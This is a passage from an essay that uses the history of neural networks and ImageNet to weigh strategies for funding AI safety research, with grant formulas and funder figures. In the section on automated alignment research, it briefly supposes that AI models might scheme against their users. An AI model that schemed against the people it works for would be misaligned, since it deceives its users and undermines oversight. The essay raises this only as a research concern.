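The delay without the three groups themselves is harder to estimate. Suppose they had stopped in 2004 but their earlier papers had remained in print. Researchers in Lugano and Bonn would still have had convolutional networks on GPUs, and Microsoft had used them for documents. According to Schmidhuber, DanNet won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and cancer detection in tissue images. His group presented it at CVPR, the leading vision conference, in July 2012. So even if Krizhevsky had never entered the field, vision researchers would have seen a winning convolutional network at their own conference three months before the date of his actual talk in Florence.

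The rivals had also stopped improving. The ImageNet winner of 2011 failed on 25.8 per cent of the photographs, and the best team without a neural network in 2012 failed on 26.2 per cent. AlexNet beat that team by almost ten percentage points, so a much worse network could have won in 2012, and probably in 2013 too. Schmidhuber argues that rectified linear units and dropout helped AlexNet but were not required to win vision contests. The AlexNet team says that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older neurons. Both can be right, because a network without these techniques could have been worse than AlexNet and still have won.

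Waiting would also have made the job easier. By 2014 researchers were using cards with a peak speed of 5.1 trillion operations per second. Running at a third of that speed, one card could have trained AlexNet in three and a half days, without splitting the network in two.

The strongest evidence for a short delay is how quickly vision researchers changed their minds. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* gives the counts of deep learning entries for the first three years, and the contest organisers give the rest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.

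| Contest | Teams | Teams or entries using deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | None |
| 2011 | 4 | None |
| 2012 | 6 | One |
| 2013 | 24 | "Vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | 36 | "Almost all" teams |

At least four teams in 2013 had lower error rates than AlexNet's 16.4 per cent. One of them, Andrew Howard, entered alone under the name of his consulting firm and had an error rate of 13.6 per cent. The University of Amsterdam team, which had won a 2011 contest with a kernel method, used hand-designed features to win the 2013 object detection contest, but rescored its results with a convolutional network. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that the vision community switched to neural networks over "the next year or two", which fits these results.

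A single consultant beat AlexNet within a year, so the craft of training neural networks can't have been very hard to learn. But Howard and the others knew that the method worked, and Krizhevsky's team had put its GPU program online for anyone to use. Their speed shows how long it takes to copy a success when the code is free, and is much weaker evidence of how long they would have taken to try a neural network without the result or the code.

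The two contests before AlexNet are better evidence on that point, and they suggest a longer delay, because even laboratories with the necessary expertise and data did not immediately combine them. The photographs were available to everyone from 2010, but none of the fifteen entries in those two years used a deep network. NEC won in 2010 with support vector machines and hand-designed features, although its Princeton laboratory had people working on neural networks for images. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had published the 2006 pre-training method with Hinton, was on an MIT team that failed on 54.4 per cent of the photographs that year.

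In Hsu's account of the Toronto work, Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and saw ImageNet as the chance to show it. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs, to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work," Hinton told the museum. Many computer science departments could have had a GPU programmer as good as Krizhevsky, but in most of them nobody would have suggested that he spend a year on neural networks, and a sensible adviser might have talked him out of it. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that around that time the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

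*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* argues that researchers committed to a type of model respond to a failure by changing its settings or blaming a shortage of data or computing, while others are more likely to try something else. For neural networks, the shortage was real. But believers in a hopeless method could have made the same excuse, so this habit only helps a field if some of its stubborn groups are right.

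The three groups were less separate than they look, since LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s. Taking away all three would remove most of one school. The other main school, in Lugano, had its own GPU expert, Cireşan, and Schmidhuber says DanNet's first successes required a precise understanding of how GPUs work internally. By 2011, then, at least two laboratories had somebody with this rare skill.

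A simple model can turn this into years. Suppose that each group able to do the work has a chance *p* of trying it in any given year. With *n* such groups, the average wait is roughly:

wait = 1/(n × p)

The ImageNet contest photographs came out in 2010 and a neural network won in 2012, so the wait with everybody present was two years. If the groups in Toronto, Montreal and New York made up half of the total chance that somebody would try a neural network in a given year, the wait without them would have been four years, a delay of two. If they made up three-quarters of it, the wait would have been eight years, a delay of six. One observed wait is very weak evidence, and the chance of somebody trying would have risen as GPUs got cheaper, so the range for this case stops at five years. The range starts at one year because the Lugano group could have entered ImageNet in 2013.

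Speech recognition would probably have been nearer the top of the range. Microsoft, IBM and Google all got the method largely through Hinton's students. The Lugano group had its own recurrent networks for speech, but it would have had to persuade the companies without the help of such contacts.

### How far to trust "someone else would have done it"

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. Kelly (2010) takes a later analysis of their list by the psychologist Dean Simonton to show that inventors are close to interchangeable.

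The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, claiming that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought that when only one person made a discovery, somebody else was usually about to make it. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many of his results unpublished, so others had to rediscover them. He also argued that scientists worry so much about being first because they have rivals close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

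But worrying about a rival does not show that the rival would have succeeded. And if every discovery with one discoverer counts as a multiple discovery that somebody forestalled, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Cavendish is also a mixed example. He had worked out what we now call Ohm's law by 1781, and although someone else was perhaps bound to discover it, Georg Ohm did not publish it until 46 years later, in 1827.

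Another weakness of lists of multiple discoveries is that they leave out discoveries made only once. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, looked for studies that estimate how often independent discovery happens. (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports his tentative estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that a given invention has perhaps an 8 per cent chance of being reinvented in the next decade. Taken literally, the second figure would imply an average wait of about 120 years. It must understate how replaceable inventors are, because few people have any reason to reinvent something that is already public. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that someone else would always have made the same invention soon afterwards.

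In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less common for others. This is a problem for the hardware explanation, because although large neural networks turned out to be a big idea, most researchers in 2010 did not expect this. It is therefore unclear how many would have been competing to develop them first.

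Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. People tend to leave out the second condition. Computing, data and the old papers would have met the first by 2010, but the persistent researchers accounted for a large part of the attention required by the second. Citing Merton to show that they were dispensable assumes that others would have supplied that attention, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

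Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines multiples as cases where people independently arrive at a "similar" theory or invention, so whether two discoveries count as the same depends on how similar they have to be. DanNet and AlexNet were similar enough for Schmidhuber to claim priority, but only AlexNet, which was trained on a million photographs, changed what most vision researchers worked on.

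The assumption that someone else would have done the work is fairly safe for the next step in an active field, but poor for a field that everybody has left. At least half a dozen teams put neural networks on graphics cards within a few years, mostly without knowing of one another, and several groups found backpropagation independently. Those were obvious next steps for people who already used neural networks or wanted to train them. But rectified linear units, which Schmidhuber dates to 1969, became popular only after Nair and Hinton published their version 41 years later, in 2010. Schmidhuber also describes dropout, from 2012, as a variant of a rule that Stephen Hanson published in 1990, so that idea may have taken 22 years to catch on. Anybody could have looked up the earlier work in the meantime.

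### With nobody after 1995

If the persistent researchers had all left the field by 1995, the 1989 zip-code paper would still have been in libraries. Gamers would still have paid for GPUs, and Li would probably have built ImageNet, since she was not thinking about neural networks when she started. But there would have been no LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, no document reader from LeCun in 1998, and no DanNet. By 2010 no professor would have had a student to assign to the problem, and anyone who read the old papers would also have read that deep networks trained poorly.

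The history of kernel methods suggests how long a method can be neglected without a determined group behind it. Researchers seem to have taken seven years, from 2007 to 2014, to compare random features directly with neural networks on large problems, although random features had simple mathematics, a friendly research community and a sound reputation. Neural networks would have had none of these advantages, so a delay of less than five years is hard to believe.

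Newcomers would also have struggled to get deep networks to work. A deep network fails if its starting weights are too small, if its neurons have the wrong activation function or if it is trained on too few examples, and fixing only one of these may not help much. Somebody who tried a deep network for a month in 2012 without success would have had good reason to conclude that the old verdict was right. The yearly ImageNet contest might not have lasted either. Li was already wondering in 2011 whether the task was too hard, and three more years of error rates around 25 per cent would not have reassured her.

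Still, researchers could have returned to neural networks in several ways. A kernel researcher working with random features could have tried training the random weights instead of leaving them fixed, which would have produced an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. Jeff Dean had researched neural networks in 1990 before moving on to other work, and he or someone like him might have returned to them once Google had enough computers. Computing also becomes about a hundred times cheaper every ten years, according to Schmidhuber, so by the early 2020s, hardware that cost as much as Krizhevsky's two cards could have trained AlexNet in about 80 minutes. A student could have tried fifty variations in a week out of curiosity, so a delay much longer than fifteen years is unlikely.

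The largest uncertainty is whether anyone would have noticed that neural networks had begun to outperform other methods. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* argues that the rise of deep learning changed how researchers compare methods, because tests with large amounts of data and computing became more common once a method did well on them. If nobody had been promoting such a method, researchers might have kept testing on small datasets, where support vector machines often do better. A newcomer's network would then have looked mediocre on the standard tests, even if it could have done well with a million photographs.

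## What each explanation advises people who fund AI safety research

Drawing on his own career, Hinton told CIFAR that basic research often has no effect for many years, and that politicians are reluctant to pay for it because they can't easily claim the credit. CIFAR calls the rise of neural networks "a testament to playing the long game". Both are defending basic research in general. AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, may lack different things than basic research does, and it may not have decades to produce results.

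Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gives other reasons for its spending. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and that organisations need to grow now to make good use of money that new donors may bring. Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that this is the time for ambitious work because AI models have only recently become good enough to help with the theory, an argument that resembles the threshold claim.

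So the advice for safety funders has to come from the history itself, and it depends on which explanation of that history is right.

### If people were the missing ingredient

A funder who accepts the patience explanation should pay for salaries and meetings in lines of research that few others will support. This money probably helps most when it goes to people who have not yet made a reputation, like Hinton's students in 2004.

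The patience explanation assumes that newcomers can't recover a field's skills from its papers. Resolution thinks this is true of alignment research, where researchers learn from mentors over many years how to judge which theorem to prove or which experiment to run. If so, anyone who wants researchers with ten years' experience in 2036 has to start paying for them in 2026. Resolution doesn't plan to do this itself. It is hiring people who need little mentoring, and it concedes that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers. Another funder could pay for their first jobs.

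It is harder to say which lines of research deserve the support. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that most safety researchers work on easy problems rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. Resolution similarly thinks that safety teams at AI companies have settled on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Resolution raises money for theory, so it has an interest in saying this.

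Unpopularity is also weak evidence that an idea is good. A funder could ask why people avoid it. Patience makes sense if they say that nobody can get results with the tools they have, which was the trouble with large neural networks in 1995. It makes very little sense if they say that somebody tried the idea properly and it failed.

By this standard, alignment theory no longer needs rescuing, because Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. A patient funder would do better to look for small groups without such a backer, including any that lose their best people to Resolution.

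### If the threshold claim is right

If the threshold claim is right, funders need only keep small groups going, at little cost, with enough people to notice when computing has become cheap enough for a method to work. The rest of the money should go to methods that improve with more computing, and to the computing and tests that would show this improvement.

Funders can get results sooner by paying for computing before its price falls. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber estimates, an experiment that would cost $100,000 in 2031 can be run in 2026 for about $1 million.

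To find out which methods improve with more computing, funders could ask researchers to test them at several sizes, as Bell Labs did with its digit readers in 1993. Suppose one method for catching dangerous behaviour misses 20 per cent of cases with a small model and 18 per cent with 100 times as much computing, while another misses 40 per cent and then 22 per cent. The second is worse at both sizes, but if each miss rate falls by the same proportion after another hundredfold increase, the second method will miss about 12 per cent and the first about 16 per cent. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, so it would be worth paying for a test at a third before relying on this projection.

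Automated alignment research, in which AI models do part of the research, is the clearest example of safety work that may expand as computing power grows. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from large-scale automation. It points out that AI models have become much better at running experiments since late 2025 and have begun to settle open questions in mathematics. Better models and more computing power would then produce more safety research without a matching increase in staff.

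The difficulty is telling real progress from apparent progress. Resolution proposes checking results twice, once by theory and once by experiment. Suppose AI models produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are right, and each check passes every right result and a fifth of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Right results | Wrong results | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one check | 100 | 180 | 36% |
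| After both checks | 100 | 36 | 74% |

The second check adds little unless it catches errors the first one misses, and an error that fools the theorist may also fool the experimenter. Resolution says automation may not work in time, even if the AI models involved are not scheming against their users. If that concern is right, money for checking results may be worth more than money for producing them.

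Delay is also more dangerous in AI safety than it was for neural networks. If neural networks had crossed their threshold in 2017 instead of 2012, nobody would have been in danger. But cheaper computing makes AI systems more powerful as well as making safety methods more practical, so a safety method that needs ten times as much computing as the system it is supposed to control will arrive about five years too late, unless somebody pays for the computing early.

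This is a reason to take Hinton's current proposal seriously. In 2023 he, Bengio and 22 others proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety (VentureBeat, *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton*). By June 2024 he doubted that companies would set aside a third of their computing, though he thought it might be feasible if all of them had to (BNN Bloomberg, *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, 2024). In 2025 he again suggested "like a third" of their computing power (CBS News, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). CBS asked the companies what share they used for safety research, and none gave a number.

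So the best-known beneficiary of patient funding is asking for more computing than any patient funder could supply. Safety researchers might not be able to use that much, since the Stanford team of 2013 had more computing than its algorithms could exploit.

Tests are the other thing to fund, because safety has no test as widely accepted as ImageNet was in vision. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes two projects that might help. Yonatan Kahn, a professor in Toronto, will use simulated particle-physics data, whose right answers are known, to study how AI systems learn as they grow. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will work on measuring failures so rare that ordinary testing never finds them.

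Rare failures are expensive to rule out. If a system fails with probability *f* on each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which gives:

n ≈ 3/f

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that means 3,000 tests without a failure, and for one in a million, 3 million. Statistical methods that need fewer tests could therefore be very valuable, as could money to run more tests.

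### If the lottery claim is right

A funder who believes the lottery claim should worry that good safety methods are being passed over because they don't suit today's chips, software or AI models. Testing a method that sends questions to an existing model costs much less than testing one that requires a new kind of model. Computer Architecture Today warns that chips built around matrix multiplication may make this problem hard to see, since nobody notices the ideas that researchers never try.

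The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), supports at least two expensive methods. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes both. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training procedure called Energy Conserving Descent. Training can end in many different networks that fit the data about equally well, and nobody can predict which one an ordinary procedure will find. With Energy Conserving Descent, the network found follows a known probability distribution, so researchers might be able to steer the procedure towards safer networks.

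Giving such a procedure a fair trial takes engineering work as well as computer time. Engineers have spent years tuning the ordinary procedures, so a new one with rough code will probably do worse even if the idea behind it is better. The 2014 comparison of kernel methods and neural networks is a good model of a fair trial. For safety funders, supporting such trials means paying engineers to write fast code for methods that don't yet have any. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offers its safety grantees help from software engineers.

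New kinds of chip are a riskier purchase. According to its *Unconventional Compute*, Schmidt Sciences also has a pilot programme for analogue and optical hardware. UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls* adds that the programme will pay for training methods designed to go with the hardware, and Granted AI puts the awards at $50,000 to $750,000. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending far more, with nearly £100 million going into a programme that aims to make the hardware for training large AI models more than 1,000 times cheaper, according to its *Scaling Compute*.

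These programmes would give unusual methods a better chance, but they aim to make AI cheaper rather than safer. By Schmidhuber's rule, costs normally take fifteen years to fall a thousandfold. If costs fell that far sooner, everyone building powerful AI would benefit, and safety researchers would have less time. A safety funder who accepts the lottery claim should therefore prefer engineers and software to new chips.

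Access to AI models may create another lottery. Resolution predicts that AI companies will keep some of their best models from the public for long periods, and that independent researchers may need strong security before they can use them. Small groups can't easily afford such security, so their methods could lose out without being tested on those models.

### What it is worth to keep a line alive

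A rough formula brings these considerations together:

value = p × D × v − c

Here *p* is the chance that the line of research is right, *D* is the number of years of delay the grant avoids, *v* is the value of having the result one year sooner, and *c* is the cost of the grant.

A programme the size of CIFAR's would cost $500,000 a year, or $5 million over ten years. Suppose its line of research has a 5 per cent chance of being right and a year gained is worth $100 million.

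| Delay avoided | Expected benefit | Benefit less cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | $2.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| 3 years | $15 million | $10 million |
| 10 years | $50 million | $45 million |

The grant breaks even if it avoids a one-year delay. Losing the CIFAR programme would have caused an estimated delay of at most a year, while losing the Toronto, Montreal and New York groups would probably have caused a longer one. On these invented numbers, patient funding is a good use of money for a supporter who keeps the groups going, but a poor one for a supporter who is one among several.

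A funder should estimate the delay in the formula by asking what would happen to the line of research if the funder's own money disappeared and everyone else's stayed. Losing every neural network researcher after 1995 would have caused a much longer delay, which is easy to use by mistake, but no single grant prevented that loss.

Many people in AI safety would say that $100 million is far too low, because they think a serious mistake could kill everyone. If a year is worth $10 billion, the same grant breaks even if it avoids a four-day delay. Almost any proposal passes that test, so the formula becomes useful only for ranking proposals. The value of a year is roughly the same for all of them, so the funder can compare *p* × *D* per dollar.

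For example, a popular line of research might have a 20 per cent chance of being right, but other funders would take over most of the work, so a grant avoids only three months of delay. The expected delay avoided is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 years. An unpopular line might have a 2 per cent chance of being right, but a grant might avoid five years of delay, so the expected delay avoided is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 years. If both grants cost the same, the unpopular line is the better choice.

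I think this is the best argument for patient funding, but it depends on an estimate that nobody can make well. Few people can tell a 2 per cent chance from a 0.2 per cent chance. If the unpopular line's chance is 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, its score falls to 0.01 and the popular line scores much higher.

### When there is a deadline

Research on how to control powerful AI may be useless if it is finished after somebody has built powerful AI and lost control of it. Suppose that the line needs ten years of support to produce its result, and that the result is worthless after year *T*. The number of years gained is then:

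years gained = the smaller of D and T − 10, or zero if T is less than 10

If the deadline is in year 12, even a grant that avoids a ten-year delay gains only two useful years. If the deadline is in year 3, the grant gains nothing, but the funder has spent only $1.5 million by then. The table shows the benefit minus the cost, using the same invented values as before.

| Delay avoided | Deadline in year 3 | Deadline in year 12 | Deadline in year 25 |
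|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | −$1.5 million | −$2.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| 3 years | −$1.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 10 years | −$1.5 million | $5 million | $45 million |

Forecasters disagree about which column applies. Coefficient Giving says that many experts now think AI could transform society within the next few years, while other forecasters expect it to take decades. A funder who assigns a two-thirds probability to year 3, and splits the rest equally between the other two dates, still has an expected net gain of $1.5 million from a grant that avoids a three-year delay. Inexpensive, patient funding can therefore make sense even for people who think they probably won't have time to benefit from it.

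This doesn't make it the best use of the money. If the deadline is in year 3, a project that could finish in two years has some value but a ten-year project has none, whatever the history of neural networks suggests. Funders who expect short timelines should mostly try to speed up research, with more computing, automation and larger teams. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for powerful AI within a few years, though it thinks most of its work would be worth doing on longer timelines too.

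The table also assumes that each extra year with the result is useful. For some safety research, all that matters is having the result in time. A grant that produces it in year 10 instead of year 13 then makes a difference only if the deadline falls between those years. An earlier deadline would be missed even with the grant, and somebody else would find the result in time for a later one. If having the result in time is worth $2 billion, and the deadline has a 5 per cent chance of falling in each of those three years, each year gained is worth $100 million. So the value of a year depends heavily on when a funder thinks the danger will come.

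### The programmes nobody remembers

The chance of success is hard to estimate from history because people remember the patient programmes that worked. If twenty funders each spend $5 million on a different unpopular idea and one idea turns out to be right, people will write books about that one. Its success will seem to have cost $5 million, although the funders spent $100 million in total to get it.

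The grants could still have been worth the money. If the successful one avoided three years of delay at $100 million a year, the twenty together gained $300 million for $100 million. But anybody who estimated *p* from the famous case would set it close to 1, and would then fund many ideas that were unpopular for good reason.

Some neural network research also disappointed, including the work on learning without labels and Hinton's capsule networks. Even a funder who had picked the right people would have paid for several of their wrong ideas.

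Safety funders can keep records of the proposals they turn down, so they don't have to rely on memory. According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, which left 41 finalists without a grant. If most of those finalists do the work anyway with other money, the fund's grants probably avoided little delay, but the grants were worth much more if most of them give up and nobody else does the work. The comparison would be imperfect, since the winners presumably had better proposals, but nobody has anything like it for neural networks in 2004.

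A patient funder also needs a rule for when to stop, since believers in any method can blame its failures on a shortage of computing. The funder could base renewal on whether the method improves with more computing, even if it still performs worse than its rivals. Schmidt Sciences already expects applicants for its safety grants to explain what the field would learn if their project failed.

### What funders buy now

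Safety funders have far more money than the people who paid for neural network research in the 2000s. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the 2025 grants of Coefficient's technical safety team alone at more than $150 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven funders, and its figures add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses and some money is counted twice, but the increase is too large for those errors to explain.

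Much of the money comes in grants that are shorter than CIFAR's were.

| Grant | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, neural networks, 2004 | $2.5 million | 5 years, renewed once |
| CIFAR, safety projects, 2025 | $100,000 each | 1 year |
| CIFAR, alignment projects, 2026 | $165,000 each | 1 year, perhaps 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences, safety | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | 1 to 3 years |
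| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory | Over $70 million | 2 years |
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million | 3 years |

CIFAR's safety programme looks quite different from the neural network programme it now celebrates. The Canadian government gave the safety programme $27 million, of which it spent $2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Each of the first ten projects could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A year is barely enough time for a postdoctoral researcher to learn a new field and look for the next job.

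*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme also began with current and emerging risks, not the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. The programme has since added theoretical alignment projects, and *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) reports eight more projects in the social sciences and humanities. This is a reasonable way to bring many kinds of researcher into a new field, but it is less suited to keeping one unpopular group together for ten years.

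Short grants can amount to patient funding if funders renew them. Coefficient Giving had supported Epoch AI for four years before the latest three-year grant. But researchers can't count on renewal. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that in February 2026 the British government expected the Alignment Project to open a second round. A later notice, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

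Funders have moved further towards the advice that follows from the threshold claim. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. Resolution's grant has a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. Resolution plans to spend the computing money on AI models that help with reasoning and on small and medium-sized experiments, not on large training runs. The base alone would have paid for about 43 five-year programmes like CIFAR's, ignoring inflation and the exchange rate.

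Smaller groups have less computing power. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the Alignment Project had £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud service. If a top GPU costs £2 an hour to rent, this pays for about 285 of them for a year, or fewer than five for each of the 60 projects. That is plenty for testing most ideas on small models, but too little to find out whether a new training procedure works at close to the scale of the leading systems.

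Lack of money no longer seems to be what limits AI safety research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but that very few people can find and judge the projects. The post is meant to recruit for Coefficient Giving, and stressing the shortage helps with that. But Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is its main constraint, and Resolution reports a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new organisations.

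Coefficient Giving has responded by deciding faster. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him start a safety institute. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, which makes a quick decision easier. An unknown researcher with an unpopular idea takes longer to assess. Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff to handle $1 billion a year, or some $14 million each, which leaves little time for a group that needs $200,000 a year and may have no results until 2034.
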